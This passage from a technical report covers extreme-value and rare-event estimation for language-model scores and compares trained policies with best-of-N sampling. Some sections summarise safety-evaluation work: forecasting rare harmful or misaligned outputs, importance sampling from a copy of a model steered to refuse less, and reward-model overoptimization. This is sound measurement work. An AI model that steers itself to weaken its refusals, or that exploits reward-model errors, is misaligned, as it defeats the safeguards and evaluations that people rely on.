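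The reference values also have problems. A run with a million shuffles gave 1.0 × 10^−4 for *Terrisporobacter*, ten times the value from a run with ten million, and that difference is far larger than sampling noise allows. The underlying test randomly subsamples the bacterial counts, and the two runs probably drew different subsamples. Tenfold discrepancies between the fit and the reference are therefore weak evidence that the fit is wrong, but a factor of 4,000 is hard to explain by subsampling.

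The second study compares the activity of 1,000 genes in immune cells from blood and from the lining of the womb in pregnancy. The existing software, which already used a generalized Pareto tail, gave a p-value of exactly zero for 328 genes. Refitting without the constraint left 197 zeros, partly because some of the original zeros had come from rounding. Refitting with the constraint left none, but the software had to raise the setting that controls the safety margin from 0.25 to 29.75 because some genes were so extreme that their p-values were too small for the computer to represent.

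For the gene GSTP1, adding the constraint changed the p-value from about 10^−301 to 10^−161. The smallest p-value in the study was 2.7 × 10^−308, or about 1,022 bits, estimated from 1,000 shuffles. Such values are not reliable measurements. However, the number of genes significant at the 0.001 level barely changed, from 923 to 922. Tail fitting is good at showing a biologist whether a p-value is below a cutoff, but measuring bits of selection requires the size of the p-value itself.

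### Exponential, normal and Hill tails

The shape parameter causes most of the trouble, so one option is to set it to a constant. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025) sets it to zero for climate simulations because the extrapolation is so sensitive to it, and finds the resulting exponential fit reasonable after a seasonal adjustment. The exponential tail has one parameter, the mean excess, and never gives a probability of zero. It overstates selection if the true tail is heavy and understates it if the true tail is bounded or normal, though understating is usually the safer error.

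Another option is to assume a normal tail. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) plots 5,000 reward-model scores for each of two partial answers that a small Llama model wrote to a competition mathematics problem. The body of each distribution was often skewed, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve cut off at a threshold. This is encouraging for the range that 5,000 samples can reach, but it does not directly test the assumption beyond that range.

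The Hill estimator, an older method for heavy tails, averages the logarithms of the ratios between high scores and the threshold w:

ξ = (1/k) Σ log(scoreᵢ / w)

The tail probability is then (k/m) × (output's score / w)^(−1/ξ). According to *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026), Kwa and colleagues (2024) applied this estimator and an adversarial search for high-scoring text to reward models based on Pythia-1.4B and Starling-7B, and concluded that the models' reward tails are light in practice.

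The Hill estimate is always positive, so it cannot by itself identify an exponential or bounded tail. To detect one, a researcher has to check whether the estimate keeps falling toward zero as the threshold rises. The estimate also depends on where the score's zero lies, which is arbitrary for a reward model. The table applies each method to the same 1,000 sky scores, assuming the 50 excesses follow the fitted curve exactly.

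| Assumption about the tail | Tail probability at 9.3 | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| None (rule of three) | below 1 in 333 | at least 8.4 |
| Generalized Pareto, fitted shape | 1 in 20,500 | 14.3 |
| Normal, matched to the mean excess | 1 in 25,000 | 14.6 |
| Exponential, scale 0.364 | 1 in 4,900 | 12.3 |
| Hill | 1 in 3,200 | 11.6 |
| Hill, after subtracting 5 from every score | 1 in 1,800 | 10.8 |

Subtracting 5 from every score doesn't change which answers are better, but it changes the Hill estimate by 0.8 bits. It doesn't affect the other methods. I would report the exponential estimate next to the fitted one, since the 2-bit gap between them quickly indicates how much the answer depends on the tail shape.

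### Bounded, coarse and saturated scores

An exponential tail is a poor choice when outputs' scores cluster near a known maximum. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) fits the tail of cosine similarities, which measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction and cannot exceed 1. The fitted shape parameter was −0.39, and the curve dropped to zero at 1. An exponential tail, which has a shape parameter of zero, put some probability above 1.

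The ceiling may only reflect how someone chose to present the score. Suppose a developer passes the sky scores through the logistic function, which maps every number into the range from 0 to 1. The scores 7.3 and 9.3 become 0.99932 and 0.99991. If the original excesses were exponential with scale 0.4, the transformed excesses have a shape of about −0.4. The order of the answers and their true percentiles don't change. A researcher can recover the original scores by taking log-odds, unless the software has rounded the transformed scores to three decimals. Rounding would put the two answers at 0.999 and 1.000 and leave most of the tail tied.

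A count of passed tests is a coarse score. If the threshold is 14 tests out of 20 and the base answers above it pass 15, 16 or 17, the 50 excesses take only three values, and no smooth curve describes them. With enough excesses, the Anderson–Darling test will reject the fit, and the plain count is then the right fallback. With few excesses, the test may not reject it, so it helps to check how many distinct values there are. A pass/fail score has no tail to fit, so a researcher can only count how often the base model passes.

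Even with a smooth score, the estimate can be wrong in a way that no check on the sample would catch. Suppose that one base answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that causes the reward model to wrongly score it 20. A set of 1,000 base answers contains no such answer about 90% of the time, and the other scores may follow the generalized Pareto curve perfectly. For a policy answer at 10.5, the fit above gives a tail probability of 1 in 195 million, but the true value is at least 1 in 10,000. Only drawing many more base samples would reveal the error.

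## How tail estimates have fared against direct sampling

A researcher who fits a curve to the tail of 1,000 scores can check it by drawing 100,000 more and counting how many exceed a given level. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ran this kind of check on Claude models. They wanted to predict whether a behaviour that never appears in a small test will appear among tens of thousands of queries. For each query they measured the *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled output shows the behaviour. The queries correspond to the reference samples in a rank study, and the elicitation probability corresponds to their score.

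### Forecasts from the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues converted each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p and has no upper limit. They assumed that these scores have an exponential tail, so that the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls linearly as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended it.

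Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability p by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of queries have probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have probabilities of at least one in 10,000. The base-ten logarithm of the minimum goes from −6 to −4, so the factor is two-thirds. The fit then gives a minimum of 10^−2.67, or about 0.002, for the top 0.01% and 10^−1.78, or about 0.017, for the top 0.001%.

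For each of 19 dangerous substances, they generated 100,000 queries asking for harmful information. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the results for much larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. As a baseline, they fitted a normal curve to all the converted scores in the test set. They also ran a version that used system prompts instead of queries and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. The table gives the average difference between the base-ten logarithms of the forecast and the true value, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

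| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specific harmful output | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that make the misaligned answer likelier | 1.05 | 4.10 |

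The share of queries above a set probability is the closest match to a tail probability. Jones and colleagues forecast it only when it was smaller than one over the size of the test set, the same situation as an output that beats every reference sample. The line was off by a factor of six or seven on average (2.5 to 2.8 bits), and the normal curve by 11 to 13 bits. Both have two free parameters, but the normal curve is fitted to the bulk of the scores. Fitting a normal curve to a whole set of reward-model scores risks the same error.

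Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets halved the line's error, so much of that error came from the random choice of queries. Averaging barely helped the normal curve, whose error was mostly bias. The line underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal curve. In one experiment, the line's overestimates grew the further it extrapolated. Such overestimates would cause a rank study to understate selection.

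Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which a model can compute without sampling. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues estimated probabilities from counts in 100 to 500 sampled outputs for each of 10,000 queries. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average and correctly predicted whether it would exceed one half 75% of the time.

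The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and the test and deployment queries came from the same source. These results are encouraging for extrapolating from 1,000 base samples to the one-in-100,000 level, but they are not evidence that extrapolation works at one in a billion.

### What a finite pool can't show

A larger check only moves the problem further out. *Whether or Where?* shows why, using a curve Q(u) that gives the average true quality of base outputs at score percentile u. The score might come from a reward model, for example, while quality is whether the answer is correct. Suppose that two such curves agree at every percentile up to 1 − δ and differ above it. If V and V′ are the average qualities of the best-of-N output under the two curves, and R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible quality, then

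|V − V′| ≤ R(1 − (1 − δ)^N) ≤ RNδ

Two curves that differ only in the top δ of samples give different results only if the best of N draws lands there, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^N. For δ = 0.001 and a quality of 0 or 1, the difference in expected quality is at most 0.01 at N = 10, 0.10 at N = 100 and 0.63 at N = 1,000. Nobody can reliably tell the two curves apart until N is around 1/δ.

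From this, the paper draws the stronger conclusion that no finite pool can rule out quality returning to that of an unselected output as N grows. For any curve, pool size K and tolerance, there is a second curve whose best-of-N results stay within the tolerance of the first curve's up to N = K, but whose quality then returns to that unselected level.

The same limit applies to tests on the scores themselves. If two score distributions differ only in their top δ, the probability that a test on m draws rejects one differs from the probability that it rejects the other by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^m. A test of fit on 1,000 scores can therefore hardly detect the reward-model error described earlier, which occurs once in 10,000 answers.

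*Whether or Where?* simulated this with scores equal to a true reward plus random error, drawing 20,000 sets of 512 candidates for each of 162 combinations of settings. Best-of-N quality rose and then fell in 24 of the 54 combinations in the main group. All 24 had heavy-tailed errors, drawn from Student-t distributions with six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, which makes the tail only a little heavier than a normal one, quality kept rising all the way to N = 512. In theory, quality must eventually return to the average for this distribution too, but 512 candidates are too few to show the reversal.

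The paper also tested 65 pairings of a reward model with a task, using 32 answers per prompt. In six pairings, all on one programming benchmark, the answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than the average answer. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy on that benchmark peaked at N = 2 and fell by 0.059 by N = 32. With three other models, any selection lowered accuracy, with drops of between 0.076 and 0.171. The other 59 pairings looked safe at N = 32, but these results don't show whether they would be safe at N = 1,000.

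On held-out prompts, the quality of the top eighth predicted where limiting N would help with an area under the curve of 0.983 (0.5 is chance). An ordinary measure of ranking accuracy did about as well, at 0.972. A measure of how widely the top scores spread out, which ignores correctness, scored 0.355, so the shape of the score tail was a poor guide to whether high-scoring answers were good. According to *Whether or Where?*, however, Hsu and colleagues' *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses a Hill estimate of the reward tail to decide whether to trust high scores. *Whether or Where?* lacked the data for a controlled comparison with that method.

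Extrapolation depends on an assumption about tail shape that researchers can test only where they have scores. With 100,000 base scores, they can fit a curve to 1,000 and check whether it predicts the one-in-10,000 level of the rest. A wrong prediction is a good reason to drop the curve, while an accurate one supports using it down to roughly that level. Extrapolating further assumes that rarer scores don't come mainly from a different kind of output.

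Even with the right family of curves, small errors can matter enormously. Yano and colleagues propose stopping best-of-N early by fitting two normal curves to the scores, one for correct answers and one for incorrect. If incorrect scores have a lower mean but a wider spread, their highest score catches up at roughly

N = exp(d²/(2e²))

where d is the difference between the means and e the difference between the standard deviations. With d = 1 and e = 0.3, this gives about 260. If the fit puts e at 0.2 instead, it gives about 270,000.

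### Importance sampling

The inequality limits what draws from the base model can show. Importance sampling gets around it by drawing from another model, the *proposal*, that writes high-scoring outputs more often, and then correcting for the difference. With k draws x₁, …, xₖ, the estimated chance that a base output scores at least s is

(1/k) Σ w(xᵢ) · [1 if xᵢ scores at least s, otherwise 0]

where the weight w(x) is the base model's probability of writing x divided by the proposal's. The estimate is right on average if the proposal can write every high-scoring output that the base model can.

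Suppose a base sample has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring high enough, half of the proposal's outputs do, and those outputs all have the same weight. Then 100 draws from the proposal give a relative error of 10%. Counting base samples would take a million draws to reach the same error.

Real weights vary a great deal because each is a product of per-token ratios. If the log of each ratio has a standard deviation of 0.2 and tokens are independent, the log of the weight has a variance of 8 over 200 tokens. Reaching a 10% error would then take about 300,000 draws, even if every output scored high enough. If the proposal generates only the first 20 tokens and the base model finishes the answer, the variance falls to 0.8 and about 120 draws suffice.

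Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use this method to estimate the probability that a model answers a given request harmfully. Their proposal is a copy of the model with its internal activations altered so that it refuses less often. They switch to the unaltered model after a chosen number of tokens, and at each step they can also blend in some of the unaltered model's probabilities. They tune these settings on a tenth of the requests.

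On five open models and 313 requests that a model should refuse, importance sampling agreed closely with plain sampling for most requests. It used 500 to 1,000 outputs per request, 10 to 20 times fewer than the 10,000 used by plain sampling. On 20 harmless questions testing flattery and 20 testing fabrication, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

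The comparison is weakest for very rare outputs, where the method would be most useful. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples had found nothing harmful, so the comparison hardly tests estimates below one in 10,000. The direct estimates near that level are also rough, since ten harmful outputs in 10,000 are compatible with a probability anywhere from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. For one request to Phi-4, importance sampling gave a probability of 5 × 10^−12 for a harmful output. That may be right, or the proposal distribution may have missed the model's most likely way of answering harmfully.

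To forecast the worst case over n unseen requests, they use

P(at least one request has a harm probability above τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n

where F(τ) is the share of requests at or below τ. They cite extreme-value theory for this step, but they take F directly from the measured requests and fit no tail. The forecast therefore gives no chance at all to a probability higher than any they had measured. They tested it on 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, using a random 30% to forecast the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but a set 2.3 times as large is hardly an extrapolation, and a random split would put rewordings of almost every request on both sides.

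Importance sampling requires the model weights of the base model and the proposal, or at least the probabilities they assign to complete outputs, so it does not suit closed models. If a rank study uses the trained policy as the proposal, drawing half the answers from the base model limits the error from high-scoring base outputs that the policy rarely produces. If each answer is weighted by its base-model probability divided by the average of its probabilities under the two models, no weight can exceed 2, and the variance is at most about twice that of direct sampling from the base model with the same number of draws.

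### When the sampler finds nothing

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, earlier compared estimators on small transformers, where they could check the estimates against very large samples. They estimated how often, over random inputs, a particular token is the model's most likely next token. On two of the models, importance sampling had average losses between 2.2 and 3.3. Their best alternative, which uses the model's internal activations, had losses of 3.8 and 4.9, and a constant guess had 6.5 and 6.9.

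Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the comparison for 256 tokens with true probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it returned exactly zero. The loss used in the earlier comparison is infinite when an estimate is zero, and Wu and Hilton had avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities. A researcher with a new model has no known probabilities to fit, so the earlier results make a method that can return zero look better than it would be in practice.

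The activation method, quadratic logit decomposition, never returned zero. It splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs to get n² candidates from n activations. Recombining treats the two parts as independent, and the method overestimated probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

The reference values came from 2^32 samples, about 4.3 billion, for each kind of input. At a probability of 10^−9, only about four occurrences are expected in that many samples, so even the reference value has an error of nearly 50%.

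### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare score through a series of less rare ones. For score levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, the chance of reaching L_K is the chance of reaching L₁ times the chance of reaching each later level given the one before. The procedure starts with a population of base outputs.

1. Set the next level so that, say, a tenth of the population scores above it.
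2. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until the population is back to its full size.
3. Change each copy at random, by moves that keep the population distributed like base outputs above the current level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches the score of interest, then multiply the shares that survived.

Splitting can reach a one-in-a-million score in six levels if a tenth of the outputs survive each one. With 1,000 outputs at each level and copies that become fully independent, the relative error is about 23%. Direct sampling would need 18.5 million samples to match that error. If each of the 900 copies per round takes ten moves to become independent, splitting needs about 46,000 generations in total.

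The third step is the difficult one. For text, a researcher could cut an answer at a random position, let the base model write a new ending, and keep the new version if it still scores above the level. If the opening words largely determine the score, most changes near the start are rejected and the copies stay alike. The estimate then varies much more than the formula suggests.

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the activations just before the model's output layer instead of editing text. The moves follow the gradient of a probability distribution fitted to ordinary activations. Their estimates centred closer to the true values than those from quadratic logit decomposition, but varied more from token to token. When the loss penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer one. When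 the loss penalised underestimates heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating is usually the safer error in a study of selection too.

The fitted curve reintroduces an assumption about the tail. Parulekar and Liu used a Student-t curve. In tuning, a normal curve with matched settings had a median loss 5.1 times as high. They traced some of their worst underestimates to a mismatch between the Student-t curve and the real activations, rather than to too few moves. Splitting on the base model's own text would avoid the curve but require the slower moves. The closest work on text that Parulekar and Liu and Angell et al. cite is by Dorman et al. (2026), who sample complete outputs with a tilt toward rare scores. According to Angell et al., those experiments measured readability in a model trained on simple children's stories.

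## Where trained models' outputs have fallen among base-model samples

Tail estimates describe only the base model, so researchers have to score outputs from both models on the same prompts to see where the trained model's outputs fall in that tail. Several groups have done this, but no published study appears to have run the full rank test and used the spread of ranks to tell a maximizer from a satisficer. Most report average scores or pass rates, for one draw and for the best of many. Those averages are enough to estimate how many base draws it takes to match one trained output, but not how the ranks are distributed.

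### Image generators on hard prompts

Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, compared the image generator SD3.5-M before and after reinforcement learning on prompts from GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image contains the requested objects. They drew 128 images from each version for each of the 800 prompts in GenEval2, a harder benchmark. A separate model that reads images answered questions about every requested object, attribute, relation and count. An image's score, between 0 and 1, is the geometric mean of the probabilities that this model gave to the correct answers.

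With 128 scored images per prompt, they could estimate the average best-of-N score for any N up to 128. Their estimator takes every possible set of N images, finds the highest score in each set and averages the results. Each set consists of N independent draws, so the estimate is unbiased. Nobody has to list the sets. If r₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ r₍₁₂₈₎ are the sorted scores, the j-th lowest is the highest in its set when the other N − 1 images all come from the j − 1 below it, which gives

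estimate = Σ r₍ⱼ₎ · C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(128, N)

For three images scoring 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the best-of-2 estimate is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.4. At N = 128 there is only one set, so each prompt's estimate depends on a single image, and only averaging over the 800 prompts reduces the noise.

The base model's average score was 0.180 for one image, 0.337 for the best of 4 and 0.685 for the best of 128. FlowGRPO is a reinforcement learning method for image generators. Its developers' released model averaged 0.235 for one image, well below the base model's best of 4. Its best of 128 averaged 0.666, also below the base model's. The two models had equal averages at about 32 draws.

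The table gives the same comparison for four trained models. It also shows how many base-model samples (N) it takes for the best one's average score to equal the trained model's. These numbers are approximate because they are interpolated between the values of N that Wang and Ying reported.

| Trained model | One image | Base draws that match it | Best of 128 | Base draws that match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
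| FlowGRPO | 0.235 | 1.6 | 0.666 | 101 |
| GRPO-Guard | 0.240 | 1.7 | 0.644 | 76 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.183 | 2.3 | 0.561 | 74 |
| AWM | 0.204 | 2.8 | 0.581 | 94 |

None of these models behaves like best-of-N sampling from the base model. If one did, the best of 128 of its outputs would match the best of 128N base outputs. With an N of 1.6, the best of 128 FlowGRPO outputs would match the best of about 205 base outputs, but it matches the best of 101.

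The satisficer and the exponential tilts don't fit these results either. They all make high percentiles more common than they are among base outputs, so the base model could never overtake a policy that followed one of them. On at least some prompts, the trained models must reach the base model's highest GenEval2 scores less often than the base model does. The base model needed 101 draws to match FlowGRPO's best of 128, which suggests that FlowGRPO reaches those scores roughly four-fifths as often. The gap was larger on ConceptMix, another held-out benchmark with 2,100 prompts, where FlowGRPO's best of 128 averaged 0.823 and the base model needed only 64 draws to average 0.822.

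These figures depend on which score is used. Training rewarded images for passing GenEval's checks, and on GenEval the base model scored 0.63 and FlowGRPO 0.95. For any score between 0 and 1, if single base outputs average μ, the best of N cannot average more than 1 − (1 − μ)^N. Matching 0.95 therefore takes the best of at least log(0.05)/log(0.37) = 3.0 base draws. On GenEval2, the same trained model matches the best of at most about two. Training seems to have selected for GenEval's checks more strongly than for what GenEval2 measures.

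These results also depend on the base model's settings. DiffusionNFT and AWM generate images at a guidance scale of 1.0, while the other two use 4.5. The guidance scale controls how strongly the generator steers an image toward the prompt. The table compares each trained model with the base model at the same scale. On GenEval2, the base model's single images average 0.100 at a scale of 1.0 and 0.180 at 4.5. DiffusionNFT's 0.183 is therefore equivalent to 2.3 draws from the base model at 1.0, but only one at 4.5. Raising the base model's guidance scale to 4.5 would have given about the same gain on GenEval2 without training.

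### How a lead at one draw disappears at 128

Wang and Ying explain the reversal by comparing the two models' scores percentile by percentile. Let Q(u) be the score at percentile u among a model's own outputs on a prompt, and let ΔQ(u) be the trained model's Q(u) minus the base model's, averaged over prompts. They call this the quantile lift. A model's average best-of-N score is the average of Q(u) weighted by the best-of-N density, N·u^(N−1). Subtracting one model's average from the other's gives

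trained model's lead at N = ∫₀¹ ΔQ(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

Suppose that training raises scores by 0.05 at every percentile up to the 98th and lowers them by 0.10 above it. For one draw, the trained model's average lead over the base model is 0.98 × 0.05 − 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.047. The best of 128 draws has a 0.98^128, or 7.5%, chance of falling below the 98th percentile, so the lead becomes −0.089. The base model overtakes the trained model at about the best of 20 draws.

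On GenEval2, the measured lift was positive for ordinary outputs and negative near the top. The lift compares scores at the same position in each model's own distribution, so it does not show where a trained output ranks among base outputs. Wang and Ying could have ranked each prompt's trained images among its 128 base images, but they published only average scores and lifts.

The other two tasks turned out differently. For text rendering, the models had to generate images containing specific text, and the score measured how closely the text that a program recognized in each image matched the request. The trained models stayed ahead for every N, though their lead shrank as N grew. The smaller lead does not show that training removed their best outputs, because the score cannot exceed 1 and the base model's best attempts eventually get close to that limit too.

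In the third task, the training reward came from a model of human preferences, and a different preference model scored the results on new prompts. The trained model's lead in score over the base model hardly changed with N. Penalized training on normally distributed raw scores would produce this pattern, since it shifts the whole distribution up. As N grows, matching a constant lead in score takes more base draws per trained output. If training raises normally distributed scores by half a standard deviation, one trained output matches about 1.8 base draws, and the best of 128 trained outputs matches the best of roughly 600.

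The GenEval2 reversal persisted with a different model as scorer, and also when one model picked the best image and another scored the pick. Stopping the training early did not prevent it. A FlowGRPO checkpoint that scored 0.88 on GenEval was already behind the base model at N = 4. BAGEL, a generator with a different architecture, showed a similar loss, with its average score for the best of 64 falling from 0.717 before training to 0.689 after.

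On prompts with three or four elements, training raised the single-image score substantially, but the gain mostly vanished at large N. On prompts with nine or ten, training barely changed the single-image score, and all four trained models were behind at N = 128.

Wang and Ying then changed the training objective from the average score of one image to a weighted sum of best-of-k averages for k up to 16. This model averaged 0.229 for one image and 0.700 for the best of 128, beating the base model on both. A control with the same setup but only the single-image objective averaged 0.207 and 0.673. So the drop in best-of-128 scores comes at least partly from rewarding each output on its own.

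### Solving a problem within k attempts

Studies of mathematics and programming usually have a pass/fail score. They report *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, which is the average best-of-k score when a pass counts as 1. Ranks are of little use here because all passing outputs tie. But a single problem still has a well-defined equivalent N. If the base model passes with probability p, best-of-N passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a trained model that passes with probability q has

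N = log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, compared pass@k before and after reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers, across several model families, sizes and training algorithms. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models had overtaken them by 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that all of a trained model's reasoning paths "are already present in the base model", and that training narrows the range of problems it can solve.

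Sampling can't fully settle whether a path is present in a base model. By the rule of three, a model that fails a problem 256 times could still have as much as a 1.2% chance of solving it on each attempt. Base models also give nearly every text some positive probability. Experiments can instead test which model solves more problems within a stated number of attempts.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found the same pattern in theorem proving, where the program Lean checks every proof. They trained a prover on about 9,600 theorems with GRPO, a common method that rewards each attempt relative to other attempts on the same problem. On 200 held-out theorems, the trained prover solved more than the base model when each had up to 16 attempts per theorem, but fewer at the largest numbers of attempts, up to 512.

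To find out why, He and colleagues sorted the attempts at each training problem by the probability that the base model gave them. GRPO usually raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, and almost never raised that of the rarest ones. This sorting ranks samples by probability instead of score, so the ranks can't be converted to an equivalent N. The pattern does explain the losses at large k, because pass@k depends most on problems that the model solves about once in k attempts. They then reduced the reward for correct proofs by up to a quarter, cutting it most for the likeliest proofs. Together with a stronger divergence penalty and a second pass over each batch, this substantially improved results at large k but slightly worsened them for one or two attempts. The loss therefore comes from the usual training recipe, not from reinforcement learning in general.

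Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a similar crossing for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its first-attempt accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points after training, while the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The test had only 30 problems, so it solved 19 instead of 20. A model that solves a problem once in 64 attempts on average will fail all 64 about 36% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. Verma acknowledges the small sample and claims the result only for that training setup.

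### Whether the curves really cross

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether the published crossings were statistically significant. A pass@k curve reuses the same attempts at every k, so neighbouring points are correlated, and separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang instead tests the whole curve of differences between the two models at once. The test multiplies each problem's deviation from the average difference by a random normal number, using the same number for that problem at every k, and repeats this 4,000 times to estimate how far the curve moves by chance. A crossing counts only if the trained model is significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at a larger one.

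With answers limited to between 3,000 and 16,000 tokens, one of nine public models narrowly met this criterion, but it no longer did after a correction for testing several models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine as evidence. All four visibly crossed their base models between k = 25 and k = 74, but three of the crossings were not significant.

Many of these tests had little power, so finding no significant crossing is weak evidence that none exists. For one model, a simulation gave a 21% chance of detecting its loss with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each, and an 80% chance would have taken 8,000 problems. Adding problems raised power much more than adding attempts at each one. In another case, about a million attempts gave 88% power when spread over 4,000 problems and 49% over 1,000.

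The limit on answer length mattered even more. An answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong, and base models tend to write longer answers. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, 31% of the base model's answers ran out, compared with 12% of DeepScaleR-1.5B's, and DeepScaleR-1.5B never fell behind. The curves crossed at 16,000 tokens, but the crossing met the criterion only at 32,000. Comparing the two models only at the lower limits would have missed that DeepScaleR-1.5B does fall behind.

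Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data, using 128 attempts per problem and a 32,000-token limit.

| Trained model | Lead at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts | Significant crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | no |
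| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | no |

The base model overtook both 1.5-billion-parameter models between about 11 and 63 attempts. One of them, ProRL, was trained with a prolonged recipe that Verma had named as an untested exception. Four models are too few to tell whether size, the training recipe or something else made the 7-billion-parameter models different.

Average pass rates give only a lower limit on the equivalent N. The base model for the two smaller models, DeepScaleR and ProRL, passed 60% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, an N of 1.2 would match DeepScaleR's first-attempt accuracy and an N of 1.4 would match ProRL's. Because some problems are much harder than others, extra samples help less and the equivalent N is higher.

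### Problems that training locks

Averages can hide large differences between problems. ProRL's base model solved each of two problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. For the first problem, the formula gives an equivalent N of about 15, with a standard error of about 4. For the second, zero successes in 128 attempts put N below about 0.2, worse than a single base draw. Yang split the trained model's attempts into halves and found 53 and 52 successes out of 64 on the first problem and none in either half on the second, so the difference between the problems is not due to chance.

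Such differences were common. On 38% of the problems, ProRL's pass rate was further from the trend than sampling noise would normally allow, where 5% would be expected from noise alone. Among problems that the base model solved only once in all its attempts, those that improved had a median increase in pass rate of two to seven times, depending on the model. When p and q are small, N is close to q/p, so this corresponds to an equivalent N of about two to seven.

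The whole loss at large k comes from the 2% to 3% of problems that the base model could solve but that became unsolvable in practice after training. Over 99% of the trained models' responses to these problems finished without running out of tokens, and they converged on one wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake. Most of these problems stayed unsolved even when Yang gave the trained models up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from.

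To check this outside public models, Yang trained several versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and tested them on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. All four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example solutions, stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

Ideally, training with a penalty for diverging from the base model multiplies the probability of the best outputs by the largest factor. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that training can temporarily do the reverse. They measure a model's coverage by the average number of draws it needs to produce an optimal response. In their example, the base model needs at most six. A basic reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the optimal response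 exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising, and recovery can take exponentially many steps. This happens even with exact gradients, and with or without the penalty.

The example has a single prompt and rewards designed to cause the failure, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is. Their remedy is to repeatedly replace the penalty's reference model with the latest policy. According to Huang and colleagues, ProRL's recipe includes such resets, but its model still lost problems in Yang's test, so resets may not be enough in practice.

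*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning changes how often a model uses different reasoning strategies. It also proves conditions under which this change expands or shrinks the set of problems the model solves within a fixed number of attempts.

### A training method that tracks percentiles

Researchers first compared reinforcement learning with best-of-N by divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) trained policies against a reward model and judged them with a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for true preferences. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence from the base model than best-of-N to raise the score by the same amount, and more to reach the point where further optimization lowered the gold score. This would happen if some of the policy's divergence came from changes that don't affect the score. Since reinforcement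 learning needs more divergence for the same gain, an equivalent N calculated from a policy's divergence is likely to be too high.

The published measurement closest to a rank study comes from Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*. They trained a policy to write summaries by imitating best-of-N from a reference model (the base model, in this report's terms). A reward model scored each summary, and they based the training reward on the summary's estimated percentile, the share of 16 reference samples for the same prompt that scored no higher. They evaluated the policy every 500 steps with 32 reference samples per prompt and plotted its average log-percentile.

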